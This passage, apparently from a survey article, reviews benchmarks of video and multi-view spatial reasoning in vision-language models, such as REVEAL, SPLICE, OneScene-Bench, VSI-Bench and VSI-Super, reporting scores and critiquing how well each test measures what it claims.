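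Tests with moving dots measure a narrow skill. A model could fail all of them and still understand a recipe video, in which each frame shows recognisable objects and the model has to relate a few distinct events.

### Which way the camera or an object moved

Detecting a change in viewpoint also requires at least two frames, though each frame can look normal. In another part of REVEAL, Sethuraman and colleagues used static scenes to simulate a camera zooming in or out, panning left or right, or tilting up or down. People named the movement correctly 98% of the time. Eight models scored between 13.7% and 24.3%, while guessing would give 16.7%.

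Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest and did better than chance. Four models scored below 16.7%, which Sethuraman and colleagues interpret as a systematic bias towards wrong answers. But with about 300 clips, guessing can easily produce a score of 14%. A safer conclusion is that these models had little or no ability to name the movement.

The researchers also varied the clip length, the frame rate and the size of the movement. Even the strongest models stayed at roughly 15% to 20%, and a more realistic 3D simulation added only about two points. On real driving footage, Gemini 2.5 Pro spotted 24 of 118 lane changes, while people spotted all of them.

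Models do somewhat better when an object moves instead of the camera. *Which Way Did It Move?* (2026) tested nine open video models on the direction of a moving object, with four options. Seven scored near the 25% expected from guessing, but Qwen2.5-VL reached 45.1% and Qwen3-VL reached 66.6%. The direction was detectable inside all nine models, whereas REVEAL found little trace of camera motion inside Qwen2.5-VL. A model can therefore answer wrongly because it barely represents the movement or because it fails to use what it represents.

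### Putting clips in order

Ballout, Wilfred and colleagues (2025), in *Can you SPLICE it together?*, tested order on a larger scale. Their benchmark, SPLICE, has 3,381 instructional videos on tasks such as changing a tyre. They cut each video into two to seven clips, one for each step, and shuffled them. A model has to put the clips back in order, and its answer is correct only if every clip is in the right place. A random order would be right 21.1% of the time, largely because almost a third of the videos have only two clips.

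The researchers also tested the models with short captions that people had written for the steps.

| | Clips only | Captions only | Clips and captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 84.9% | not tested | 83.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 51.1% | 52.7% | 69.4% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 29.9% | 54.0% | 57.1% |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 29.0% | 47.7% | 48.6% |

Gemini did about as well with the captions alone as with the clips alone, so the order of the clips in many videos can be worked out from general knowledge of the task. A model could recognise the step in each clip and sort the steps into their usual order without comparing visual details, such as whether the wheel is already off the car. SPLICE requires information from several clips, but a correct order is weak evidence that a model tracked a change from one clip to the next.

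Captions improved the models' scores but not people's, and Ballout and colleagues infer that models rely more on expectations from language than on visual understanding. Alternatively, the models may often have failed to recognise what a clip showed, and the captions supplied that information. The clips did help Gemini, which scored almost 17 points higher with clips and captions than with captions alone. Qwen2-VL gained only three points.

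The human score is biased upward. Four of the paper's authors ordered the clips, and they removed videos whose order two of them independently judged to be unclear, so the remaining videos are ones that people can usually solve. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are little evidence of how current models perform.

### Noticing that the order is wrong

REVEAL also tests whether models notice when someone has tampered with a video. Spatial changes, such as an inserted object, a colour shift or added noise, are visible in single frames. Temporal changes, such as shuffled footage or a cut of several seconds, appear only across frames. Gemini 2.5 Pro detected 91.3% of the spatial changes but only 30.6% of the temporal ones, while people detected 93% and 97%. The 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL scored 56.2% on spatial changes, compared with 19.3% for the 7-billion-parameter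 version, but both scored just under 3% on temporal changes.

This gap may exaggerate how poorly the models track time. The models wrote free-form descriptions of the videos, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether they had identified the change. Ordinary films are full of cuts, so a model may process a jump correctly without treating it as an anomaly, whereas a large inserted object is much more obviously out of place.

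*What's the Catch?* (Hradil and Sánchez Villegas, 2026) tested whether five small open models could tell if two neighbouring frames had been swapped in a short sequence of stills. The sequences showed colliding objects, road traffic or competitive dives. The best result on any of the four datasets was 57.4%, where guessing gives 50%. When the researchers instead replaced a frame with random noise, the best result was 99.6%.

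Hradil and Sánchez Villegas acknowledge that a frame of noise is far easier to spot than a swap, so these two scores don't isolate the effect of time. The human results are a better comparison. On a sample of 72 sequences from each dataset, people detected 75% to 92% of the swaps, while no model exceeded 70%. When the researchers asked where the swap was, Qwen3-VL-8B tended to answer "position 2" regardless of the swap's location.

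The same model uses frame order on some questions, as Rahman's shuffling tests showed, but it rarely detects implausible sequences. Larger models may do better, since detection improved from the 4-billion-parameter to the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL.

### Following a scene from beginning to end

Two benchmarks from 2026 test newer models on less artificial tasks, such as following a hidden object or counting events. *Watch, Don't Glance* (Hanif, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces GRIP-V, a benchmark of computer-generated clips of gears, liquids, chess pieces and other systems. Its questions include which way a gear turned and where a cup went while it was out of sight. The program that draws each clip also computes the answers, which avoids human annotation errors.

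The best of eleven open models, Qwen3.6-27B, answered 55.6% of 100,000 questions correctly. Always choosing the most common answer letter in each group of questions would have scored 28.1%. On a subset that people also answered, the model scored 61.1% and people scored 91.2%. The researchers switched off the models' extended reasoning where they could and asked for only a letter, so these scores may understate what the models can do.

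GRIP-V also has the single-frame control that REVEAL lacks. Hanif and colleagues tested five models on a sample of 10,000 questions, showing them only the last frame of each clip. On the scale below, 0 is the score for always giving the most common answer letter, and 100 is a perfect score.

| Model | Full video | Last frame only |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 30.2 | 15.6 |
| Molmo2-8B | 26.0 | 19.8 |
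| Gemma-4-31B | 22.9 | 8.8 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 22.3 | 7.6 |
| InternVideo2.5-8B | 11.8 | 10.2 |

Three of the models lost 14 to 15 points when shown only an image of the final scene, so they use more of the video than that. Some of the Gemma models' loss may instead come from their refusals to answer from a single image, which the scoring counted as errors. Molmo2 kept three quarters of its score. Writing questions to require motion, as the researchers did for most of these, therefore doesn't guarantee that a model combines frames to answer them.

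Shuffling supports the same conclusion for the stronger models. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and Gemma-4-31B each lost about 10 points, but a smaller Gemma model lost only 1.5. Most of the difference remained after the researchers excluded questions that refer to the on-screen clock.

Detecting a broken rule was much harder than answering questions about what happened. Some clips contain one illegal chess move, and the model has to say whether a piece broke the rules and, if so, which piece. Qwen3.6-27B, Molmo2-8B and Keye-VL-1.5-8B found none of the 25 illegal moves, because they almost always answered that nothing had gone wrong. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next often reported violations that weren't there. Across the three kinds of clip with possible violations, it correctly recognized only 14% of the clips that had none.

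*Benchmarking Visual State Tracking in Multimodal Video Understanding* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses real footage as well as computer-generated clips. Its benchmark, VSTAT, has 1,500 questions, such as how many pages someone turned, which word someone typed or how many shots each basketball player took. The score gives partial credit for counts close to the right number. People scored 90.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro about 44 and Gemini 3 Flash about 40. Every open model scored lower than it would have by always giving the most frequent answer for each task.

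To find the cause, Yu and colleagues slowed down computer-generated clips so that each event filled more frames. This helped only a little, so missed frames probably don't explain most of the errors. More thinking did not help either. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 44.4 at its low thinking setting and 43.9 at its high one. But when the researchers replaced simple clips, such as one of a rolling die, with a written account of every event, Gemini solved the tasks almost perfectly. It could track the die's position from text, so the difficulty lay in extracting the events from the video. This comparison covers only tasks simple enough to write down, and with a written account the model no longer has to work out which events matter.

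In a preliminary evaluation, Yu and colleagues found that agents with more tools still fell well short of people. They tested a specialised video agent and two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, which can write and run programs to examine the frames. Code should help most where a standard algorithm can extract the missing signal, as optical flow did for many of the words and objects in SpookyBench. To count each basketball player's shots, a program would also have to recognise the players and follow them as they pass behind one another.

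## Counting and comparing objects across several photographs of one scene

To combine photographs taken from different sides of a room, a model needs *cross-view correspondence*, which means recognising that objects in two images are the same physical object. This is harder than following an object through consecutive video frames, which usually look much alike. A chair may face the camera in one photograph and stand half behind a table in another, with an identical chair beside it.

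Counting tests this directly. Suppose two photographs of a room show three chairs each, and two of the chairs appear in both. If $S_1$ and $S_2$ are the sets of chairs in the two photographs, the total is

$$|S_1 \cup S_2| = |S_1| + |S_2| - |S_1 \cap S_2| = 3 + 3 - 2 = 4$$

Taking the larger of the two counts gives three, and adding them gives six. To reach four, a model has to work out which chairs appear in both photographs. One way is to draw a map of the room from above that marks each chair once, however many photographs show it. *Imaginative Perception Tokens Enhance Spatial Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) uses such maps in training.

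For many pairs of photographs, a model can count the objects correctly without matching objects between them. If both photographs show the same three chairs, or if one shows three chairs and the other shows only two of them, the answer is three. In both cases, the highest count from a single photograph is the correct total.

### When the larger count is not enough

*OneScene-Bench* (Suhas, Das and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built around this distinction. It has 700 counting questions, each about two photographs of a real place, divided into three groups. In 200 "complete overlap" pairs, both photographs show the same objects. In 300 "subset" pairs, one photograph shows only some of the objects in the other. In 200 "complementary" pairs, each shows at least one object that the other lacks, as with the four chairs. A VLM proposed the questions, and people checked every object and answer.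 The prompt tells the model that both photographs show the same scene and that it should not count anything twice.

All twelve models did worst on the complementary pairs. Their scores ranged from 45.5% to 81.5% on pairs with complete overlap and from 4.5% to 50.0% on complementary pairs. The table gives scores for seven of the models.

| Model | Complete overlap | Subset | Complementary |
|---|---|---|---|
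| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 81.5% | 76.7% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 70.0% | 69.3% | 38.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 61.0% | 63.3% | 35.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 70.0% | 70.7% | 34.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.5% | 43.3% | 18.5% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 72.0% | 57.3% | 14.5% |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 54.0% | 26.7% | 4.5% |

The subset pairs are the best comparison for the complementary pairs, because in both groups the two photographs show different sets of objects. The first five models in the table score about the same on subset pairs as on complete overlap, so a difference between the photographs doesn't by itself lower their scores. Their scores fall by 25 to 37 points on complementary pairs, where the larger of the two counts is no longer the right answer.

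Missing correspondence may not be the only cause of the drop, because the three groups use different scenes and probably contain different numbers of objects. Without photographs, four open models scored 34% to 41% on complete overlap, 14% to 28% on subset pairs and 1.5% to 13.5% on complementary pairs, probably because complementary pairs contain more objects and guessing a small number is less often correct. Larger groups are also harder to count. But guessing can't explain most of the drop. Without photographs, Qwen3-VL scored 11 points lower on subset pairs than on complete overlap, but with photographs its score was the same for both.

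The complementary group has only 200 questions, so GPT-5.5's lead over Gemma and Qwen3-VL is within the margin of error. The twelve models do not include the strongest of late 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Answers that equal the larger count

To find out how models arrive at their totals, Suhas and colleagues had four open models count the objects in each photograph separately. They then checked whether the answer for the pair equalled the larger of the model's own two counts or their sum. The results for complementary pairs were:

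| Model | Correct | Equals the larger count | Equals the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-2-8B | 18.0% | 62.0% | 4.5% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 14.5% | 51.0% | 11.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 34.0% | 39.0% | 18.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 35.0% | 34.0% | 17.5% |

All four models gave the larger count at least roughly twice as often as the sum. When the overlap was complete, which makes the larger count the right strategy, their answers matched it 68% to 82% of the time.

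A model that answers three chairs instead of four may have used only the photograph with more chairs, counted each photograph and reported the higher number, or tried to match the chairs and wrongly decided that it had already counted the fourth. The agreement figures can't distinguish between these possibilities. An answer equal to the sum of the two photographs' counts is also ambiguous, because the sum is correct for any complementary pair with no objects in common. The check does not cover GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.7 Flash, whose errors may follow a different pattern.

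### Objects that should appear in both photographs

In a second test in OneScene-Bench, a model must judge whether two photographs could show the same scene. An image generator adds an object, such as a fire extinguisher, to one photograph. The two photographs contradict each other only if the other one also shows the part of the room where the object stands, because the object should then be visible in both. Consistent and contradictory pairs both contain an added object, so a model can't succeed merely by noticing it and has to work out whether the other camera would have captured that spot.

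The twelve models scored between 47.0% and 55.7% on 300 balanced questions, where guessing gives 50%. All the scores are within the range that guessing could produce. GPT-5.5 scored 54.3% and Gemini 3.7 Flash 49.0%. LLaVA-OneVision-2 and Phi-4 always answered that the photographs were consistent.

A model can score 50% by never noticing the added object, or by noticing it and treating every difference as a contradiction. Gemini 2.5 Pro detected most of the spatial changes in the REVEAL videos, so at least one model can detect broadly similar edits. The prompt's wording may also contribute, because it lists "extra object" as an example of a clear inconsistency, and a model that took this literally would reject the compatible pairs too. Suhas and colleagues give no human score for the task, so it is unclear how many people would read the instruction as intended.

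### Which object is closer

The same models do much better on the third task, in which they must decide whether object B is physically closer to object A or object C. The objects may be split across photographs, for example with A and B visible in one and B and C in the other. GPT-5.5 answered 92.7% of these 300 questions correctly and Gemini 3.7 Flash 89.7%.

Some of the questions can be answered without the photographs. Qwen3-VL-32B scored 63.7% without them and 85.3% with them. General knowledge probably helps, since a keyboard is usually closer to a monitor than to a door. Without the photographs, InternVL3.5-38B scored 55.3% and LLaVA-OneVision-2 scored 54.7%, only slightly better than guessing. Gemma-4-31B scored 1.7% because it refused to answer 293 of the 300 questions, which is appropriate when the images are missing.

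The photographs therefore add about 22 points to Qwen3-VL's score and 25 to InternVL's. It is less certain that both photographs contribute, because Suhas and colleagues favoured questions for which a second photograph adds useful evidence but did not test the models with only one. GPT-5.5 has no score without photographs, so we can't tell how much of its 92.7% comes from knowledge and how much from vision. The task is easier than counting in another way, because the question names the three objects and the model never has to decide how many similar ones there are.

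### Longer reasoning and more photographs

Writing out a chain of reasoning mostly made models worse at counting in OneScene-Bench. Suhas and colleagues compared versions of three open models with and without this extended reasoning. The table shows how many percentage points each model gained or lost with it.

| Model | Complete overlap | Subset | Complementary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | −11.0 | −13.7 | −7.5 |
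| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | −5.5 | −7.4 | −11.0 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | −44.5 | −8.3 | +1.5 |

Only Kimi-VL improved, and only on complementary pairs, from 10.0% to 11.5%. Ke, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *VIEW2SPACE*, also found that explicit reasoning did not help open models with questions about several views and sometimes hurt their performance. They found much of the reasoning repetitive and only loosely connected to the images. Neither comparison includes the large closed models, for which reasoning may work better.

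Suhas and colleagues extended the complete-overlap questions to as many as six photographs, all showing every object. Accuracy rose at first but peaked before the sixth photograph for all four models tested. Missing evidence can't explain the later decline, because any one of the photographs contains the whole answer. But each added photograph shows every object again, giving the model another chance to recount it.

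### Other tests with several views

*MultiView-Bench* (Zhang, Sui and colleagues, 2026) gives a more favourable picture of recent models. Its scenes are simple computer-generated arrangements with three coloured axes. For each axis, the model has to say whether one object lies in the positive direction from another, in the negative direction or level with it. There are 27 possible answers, so random guessing would be right 3.7% of the time.

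With a single slanted view, none of the fifteen models reached 34%. Six views raised the scores of all eight newer models, by 25.5 points on average. GPT-5.6 Sol improved from 18.0% to 63.3%, the best result on the hardest version of the task, and Claude Opus 4.8 improved from 24.3% to 56.3%. These gains are unlikely to come from having a clearer view to choose from, because the newer models averaged 77.5% on another version of the test that requires at least two pictures for a complete answer. That version uses three flat views (front, side and top), each showing only two of the axes. When Zhang and colleagues instead asked about each view separately and merged the answers, the newer models' average hardly changed, while that of the seven older models rose from 37.0% to 46.3%.

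These results are consistent with the low scores for complementary photographs. In MultiView-Bench, the question identifies both objects by their shape, so a model can find them in every picture without comparing pictures. Recent models can evidently combine facts from several views when they don't have to decide which objects in different views are the same.

Most of the remaining errors in MultiView-Bench came from misreading the directions of the axes. Turning the axes by 135 degrees in the flat views lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 79.0% to 37.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 83.7% to 66.0%. The models often answered as if the axes pointed in the conventional directions, even though the picture showed others, much as GPT-4o relied on textbook anatomy when CT slices were mirrored.

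VIEW2SPACE uses realistic computer-generated rooms and more difficult combinations of cameras, such as a drone and a person at eye level. On multiple-choice questions, where guessing gives 28.6%, GPT-5 scored 59.9%, while most other models were slightly above chance. The later GPT-5.2 scored 37.1%. On counting, GPT-5-mini had the best score without special training, at 38.7%.

The models did worst when they had to draw a box around the object asked about. The overlap between GPT-5's boxes and the correct ones averaged 8%, and for most open models it was below 3%. Ke and colleagues take the drop from multiple choice to boxes as a sign that models struggle to integrate sparse views once guessing becomes harder. But drawing an accurate box is a separate skill. Qwen3-VL-4B reached an overlap of 17%, about twice GPT-5's, although it answered only 35.2% of the multiple-choice questions correctly.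 The low box scores may therefore reflect limited training in drawing boxes as much as a failure to combine views. Training on similar scenes raised the box scores considerably.

In *Seeing from Another Perspective* (Yeh, Wang and colleagues, 2025), people correctly answered 82.0% of 250 questions about real scenes, compared with 52.4% to 60.8% for five models of the time. The questions come from All-Angles Bench, which covers activities such as cooking and basketball filmed from several sides. On counting, people scored 86.3% and the best model scored 70.6%. The gap was wider when the task was to put the cameras in order around the scene. People scored 88.9% and the best model scored 38.9%, close to the 33% expected from guessing among three options.

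All-Angles Bench also asks many of its questions twice, with the views swapped or the wording changed. On questions about relative distance, GPT-4o got one version right and the other wrong about 70% of the time, and five other models did so about 40% of the time. A model that had worked out the layout of the scene should answer both versions consistently. In OneScene-Bench, swapping the two photographs changed the overall scores of four open models by at most four points in 18 of 20 comparisons. This is only weak evidence of stability, because individual answers may still have changed.

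The widest gap between people and models was on MindCube, a benchmark of 21,154 questions from *Spatial Mental Modeling from Limited Views* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025). Most questions concern objects that the photograph in question doesn't show, such as what is behind the camera. People scored 94.6% on a smaller version, while no model exceeded 48% on the full benchmark, where guessing gives about 32%. Newer models have closed part of the gap. *Spatial-TTT* (2026) reports 63.9% for Gemini 3 Pro on the smaller version, and *SpatialMind* (2026) reports 71.6% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 56.4% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Small differences between such reports mean little, because scores for the same model can vary widely. *SpatialMind* gives Qwen3-VL-4B 25.4%, whereas Ke and colleagues measured 36.7% on the smaller version.

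GPT-5's results on MindCube depended strongly on how the camera moved. It scored 93.3% when the camera turned on the spot, but only 34.2% when the photographs were taken from around a central object and each showed that object in front of something different. Ke and colleagues point out that MindCube questions often describe in words how the views relate. If the camera only turns and the question gives the direction of each view, a model can work out where things are around the observer without matching any objects between photographs.

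### Failing to see an object or failing to match it

You can't tell from a wrong total whether the model missed a chair or saw it and confused it with another. The complete-overlap questions in OneScene-Bench help separate these errors because either photograph contains the full answer. GPT-5.5 got 30% of them wrong. Few such errors come from counting everything twice, at least in the open models, whose answers equalled the sum of their two separate counts on 4% to 13.5% of the questions but were wrong on 28% to 44.5%. Qwen3-VL's answer equalled the larger of its two separate counts on 82% of the questions but was correct on only 70%, so on at least 12% it repeated a miscount it had made with one photograph.

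Such mistakes compound in complementary pairs, where the model has to see the objects in both photographs correctly. Suppose GPT-5.5 counts correctly in one photograph 70% of the time and its errors in the two are independent. Even with perfect matching, it would then score only about 49% ($0.70 \times 0.70$), not far above its actual 38.5%. The same calculation gives 66% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, which scored 50.0%, and 52% for InternVL3.5-38B, which scored 14.5%. These estimates are crude, since a model may make the same mistake in both photographs and the scenes in the two groups differ. They still suggest that poor matching is the main problem for InternVL but perhaps the smaller one for GPT-5.5.

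Yeh and colleagues took 55 scenes in which one view showed everyone, then cropped the footage so that some people were visible only in one view and some only in another. Models usually counted correctly when everyone appeared together and often failed when the people were split up. GPT-4o sometimes gave the highest number visible in any one view. The people to be counted were the same in both versions, so their number can't explain the difference, and the people in each cropped picture should be easier to count than those in the original.

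They then told the models to describe each person's appearance, compare the descriptions across views and count the distinct people. This helped GPT-4o considerably when the people were split up. The instruction adds no visual information, so GPT-4o must have been able to detect at least some of the people it had left out. InternVL2.5-38B, which already counted well, did not benefit in the same way, and its results sometimes got worse.

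Matching can also fail when a model recognises both objects. Zhang (2026), in *Seen but Unsaid*, showed models two pictures containing the same four shapes in different positions. One shape in the first picture was marked, and the models had to choose its copy in the second from options A to D. Zhang also tested Qwen3-VL-8B on each half of the task separately, using shapes with familiar names. The model could usually name the marked shape, and it always found the right letter when given a name. Together these success rates predict about 82% on the full task, but the model scored 63%. With squiggles that have no names, it scored 41%.

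Results on real photographs are similar. *SOCO* (2026) finds that current models are better at locating part of an object from a description than at finding the part that corresponds to one marked in another image. *Towards Cross-View Point Correspondence in Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes models that identify the right kind of object in the second view but choose the wrong point on it.

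A description can therefore help a model match an object across photographs, as it did when GPT-4o described each person before counting. It helps less with the four chairs if they all look alike, because then only their positions in the room distinguish them, and the model has to work out where each camera stood.

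## Whether benchmarks of 3D scenes and walkthrough videos measure spatial understanding

Some benchmarks use a video filmed on a walk through a building, or a 3D scan of its rooms, instead of a handful of photographs. Their questions cover distances, room sizes, object counts and routes. Researchers often treat the scores as a measure of spatial understanding because answering seems to require combining many views into one layout. Since 2025, several audits have found that models can guess many of the answers and that some of the official answers are wrong.

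### What VSI-Bench asks

VSI-Bench, from the 2025 paper *Thinking in Space*, has 5,130 questions about videos of 288 indoor scenes. Four of its eight tasks require a number: the count of one kind of object, the distance between two objects, the length of an object's longest side, or the size of the room. In the other four, which are multiple choice, the model picks the object nearest to a given one, the direction of an object for someone standing at a second object and facing a third, the turns a route requires, or the order in which objects appear. For every task except routes, a program generated the questions by filling in templates from 3D annotations of the scenes.

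Numerical answers earn partial credit, called mean relative accuracy (MRA). If $y$ is the correct number and $\hat{y}$ the model's answer,

$$\text{MRA} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{\theta \in \{0.50,\,0.55,\,\dots,\,0.95\}} \mathbb{1}\!\left(\frac{|\hat{y}-y|}{y} < 1-\theta\right)$$

The answer "2" therefore earns full credit when there are two chairs, 0.4 when there are three and nothing when there are four.

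Early general models did poorly. GPT-4o scored 34.0, no better than always giving the most common answer for each task, and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 45.4. Gemini 3 Pro later scored 60.5, according to *ReVSI* (2026), and the lighter Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 53.1, according to *Space-X* (2026). Small models with special training score higher. *Cambrian-S* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports 67.5 with 7 billion parameters, while *World As a Program* (2026) reports 69.7 and *SpatialSpeak* (2026) reports 73.0, both with 4 billion. Such training may teach models to work out the layout of a room, or it may teach them the benchmark's usual answers.

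### A model trained on the questions alone

Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, measured how much a model could gain from the second kind of learning. Three of them had also created VSI-Bench. They divided the test questions into five parts, trained Qwen2-7B, a language model without vision, on the questions and answers in four parts, and tested it on the fifth. They repeated this with each part held out in turn, so the model answering each question had not trained on it.

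| Benchmark | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench, numerical | 24.0 | 46.0 |
| VSI-Bench, multiple choice | 25.5 | 39.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 |
| MMMU, multiple choice | 34.2 | 33.6 |

MMStar is a set of image questions screened to check that they depend on the images. Before training, its questions look about as hard to guess from text alone as VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions, so an ordinary text-only baseline would not have revealed the difference. By contrast, the questions in MMMU, a test of academic knowledge, contain few patterns to learn. However, GPT-4o answers 52.3% of the multiple-choice ones correctly without the images, mostly from what it already knows.

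Answers in VSI-Bench follow simple patterns. More than half of the counting answers are "2", and always giving that answer scores 62% under the scoring rule. Dishwashers average 90.4 cm, with a standard deviation of 3.4 cm. A small statistical model that learned the typical size of each kind of object scored 61.4 on object size, close to the 64.3 that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored with the videos. The statistical model had an advantage because it learned those sizes from the answers to other test questions.

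Models under test don't normally have those answers, but they can learn the same patterns from training questions made in the same way. Brown and colleagues trained LLaVA-Video-7B on 10,000 such questions about other scenes. Its score rose by 20.4 points to 57.1 with the videos, and by 18.8 points to 44.7 without them.

The researchers then used hand-written filters to remove 2,768 of the most predictable questions, leaving 2,362 in VSI-Bench-Debiased. On this version, the trained LLaVA-Video scored 48.7 with the videos and 32.0 without them. The gap widened from 12.4 to 16.7 points, whereas removing the same number of questions at random left it at 12.4. The filters therefore removed questions that the model could answer without the videos, but not all of them, since training still raised the score without videos by 11.7 points. The filters also removed 86% of the medium-difficulty questions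 about direction and only 2% of the easy ones, so a model's scores on the two versions aren't directly comparable.

### What a guessable question leaves open

The audit shows that a correct answer on VSI-Bench is weak evidence of spatial understanding, but not how any particular model reached its answers. A model that gives a dishwasher's size as 90 cm may have recalled the usual size or estimated it from the video, and the answer is the same either way.

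Comparing scores with and without the videos gives a partial answer. An early version of Cambrian-S scored 66.1 with the videos and 46.9 without them, a gap of 19 points. The gap for LLaVA-Video before its extra training was 11 points, so Cambrian-S evidently gets more from the videos. But with the videos, Cambrian-S may work out some answers that it could also have guessed, so guessing may account for less than 46.9 of its 66.1 points.

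The gap also doesn't show that a model combined frames, because many of VSI-Bench's distance questions are about objects less than a metre apart, which often appear together in one frame. *ReVSI* rebuilds the benchmark without these questions and adds more pairs of objects that are far apart.

It also tests grounding, much as erasing an organ from a scan does. For 997 counting questions, the researchers removed every frame that showed the object to be counted, so the correct answer became zero. In another run, they replaced the whole video with black frames. The table shows how often each model answered "0".

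| Model | Frames with the object removed | Black video |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 74.0% | 99.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.3% | 94.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 50.5% | 100% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 9.1% | 1.2% |
| Cambrian-S-7B | 1.1% | 0.0% |

Cambrian-S reports objects even when the screen is black, but it may still count chairs when they are visible. VSI-Bench asks only about objects that occur at least twice, and most specialised models train on questions generated in the same way, so Cambrian-S may have learned that the answer is never zero.

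A low score on black videos can mislead too. On object size, InternVL3.5-8B scored 65.0 with real videos and 50.3 with black ones, so typical sizes alone could account for most of its score. Qwen3-VL-8B fell from 65.3 to 0.7, which shows that it responds differently when the picture is missing. With a real video, it could still recognise a dishwasher and give the usual size without measuring anything.

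### When the official answers are wrong

VSI-Bench takes its answers from 3D reconstructions, which sometimes omit objects that are plainly visible in the video. A model that counts correctly then loses points, and one trained on similar annotations may learn to reproduce the errors. *ReVSI* re-annotated 381 scenes by hand and wrote new questions. Gemini 3 Pro's counting score rose from 45.3 on VSI-Bench to 60.1 on the new version, while Qwen3-VL-32B's fell from 74.0 to 46.9.

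Over the seven tasks that the two benchmarks share, Cambrian-S fell from 65.7 to 49.1 and Gemini 3 Pro rose from 57.2 to 60.9, which reverses their ranking. The loss of shortcuts doesn't explain all of Cambrian-S's fall, because the new questions are also more varied, and some ask for the farthest object instead of the nearest, a wording that VSI-Bench never uses. Specialised models can also do well on the corrected version, since *World As a Program* reports 66.1 with a 9-billion-parameter model.

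Another problem is that VSI-Bench's answers assume the model receives the full video, often thousands of frames. Many models get only 16 or 32, which may not show the object in question. *ReVSI* has separate questions and answers for each number of frames. *ReSTI* (2026) found similar faults in STI-Bench, another test of space and motion in video, and excluded 282 questions.

### Cambrian-S and videos that last for hours

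Yang and colleagues see VSI-Bench as only a first step, because its videos are short and each shows a single scene. Their goal, which they call spatial supersensing, is for a model to build an internal picture of the 3D world from continuous video, update it, and use it to predict what comes next. They do not claim that Cambrian-S achieves this. They built two tests, together called VSI-Super, to measure progress toward it.

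In the recall test, an image editor adds an unusual object, such as a teddy bear, to four places in a video of a room. The researchers join this video to other room tours to make one that lasts between ten minutes and four hours. The model must then choose, from four options, the order in which the object appeared in the four places. For the counting test, the researchers also join room tours, and the model must give the total number of one kind of object, such as chairs, in all of them.

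Cambrian-S-7B did poorly on both tests despite training on 590,000 spatial questions. Its recall fell from 38.3% on ten-minute videos to 6.0% on one-hour videos, and its counting score was already down to 0.6 at ten minutes. Yang and colleagues therefore added a module that predicts the encoding of the next frame. They use the difference between the predicted and actual encodings as a measure of surprise.

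For recall, the system compresses unsurprising frames and stores them in a memory of fixed size, which it searches when the question arrives. For counting, it treats a very surprising frame as the start of a new room. It then counts the objects in the stretch of video just finished and clears its buffer, and it combines the counts at the end. With these methods, recall was 45.0% on ten-minute videos and 40.0% on one-hour videos, and the counting score on ten-minute videos was 42.0. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 41.5% for recall and 10.9 for counting on one-hour videos, and could not process two-hour ones. Yang and colleagues conclude that predicting and selecting input is more promising than giving models ever longer inputs.

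### Four matching frames and a video played six times

Udandarao, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Spatial Supersensing Without Spatial Supersensing*, tried a much simpler method on the recall test. Their program, NoSense, uses a model that rates how well a picture matches a phrase. The program takes one frame per second, keeps the four that best match "teddy bear", and compares each with the names of the four places. It then picks the option whose order fits best. It scored 98.3% on ten-minute videos and about 95% on four-hour ones.

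No single frame is enough to answer a recall question, and NoSense combines four frames in the right order. The test therefore requires a limited form of integration. But NoSense has no information about where anything is in a room, so a high score can't be evidence of spatial understanding.

For the counting test, Udandarao and colleagues joined ten-minute videos to copies of themselves. Repeating a tour doesn't change the number of different chairs in it. Cambrian-S's score fell from 42.0 to 3.6 with three copies in a row, and to zero with six. The score did not collapse like this on ordinary videos of the same length. The scoring rule gives no credit for a count that is 50% too high, so a low score doesn't show how large the errors were, but the predicted counts grew roughly in proportion to the number of copies.

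The error comes from adding up the counts. This works only if every new stretch of video shows a new place, which is always true in the counting test but often false in a real building. Adding the counts from two photographs of the same chairs produces the same error. A repeated clip should be the easiest revisit to recognise, because the frames are identical. The experiment covers only Cambrian-S with its counting procedure, so it provides little evidence about how other models would handle a return to the same room.

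Yang and colleagues replied on 20 November 2025, and the critique includes their reply as an appendix. They called the experiments sound but disagreed about recall. They compared their test to hiding a sentence in a long document, which they said still measures how well a language model handles long texts even though a search function finds the sentence at once. They had also assumed that the model does not know the question while it watches, and said they would make this clearer. They accepted the criticism of the repeated videos as a known limitation, and said they had left out revisits at first because including them makes the problem much harder.

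Udandarao and colleagues are wrong to say that NoSense and Cambrian-S work under the same constraints. NoSense is told from the start to look for a teddy bear, while Cambrian-S has to select what to keep before it receives the question. But this difference doesn't make recall a spatial test. A program could store one encoding per second, or 14,400 for a four-hour video, and search them once it had the question. Its memory would grow with the video, so withholding the question makes recall a test of selective memory, which still does not involve the layout of a room.

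*Towards Spatial Supersensing in the Wild* (Gu, Xin and colleagues, 2026) replaced the joined clips with 442 unedited videos averaging 39 minutes. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 44.4 overall, GPT-5.4 34.5 and Cambrian-S-7B 34.2. In one task, the model sees four places from new angles and has to put them in the order the camera passed them. Gemini answered 63.8% of these questions correctly, which suggests that it can recognise a place from another angle. All the other models scored near or below the 25% expected from guessing.

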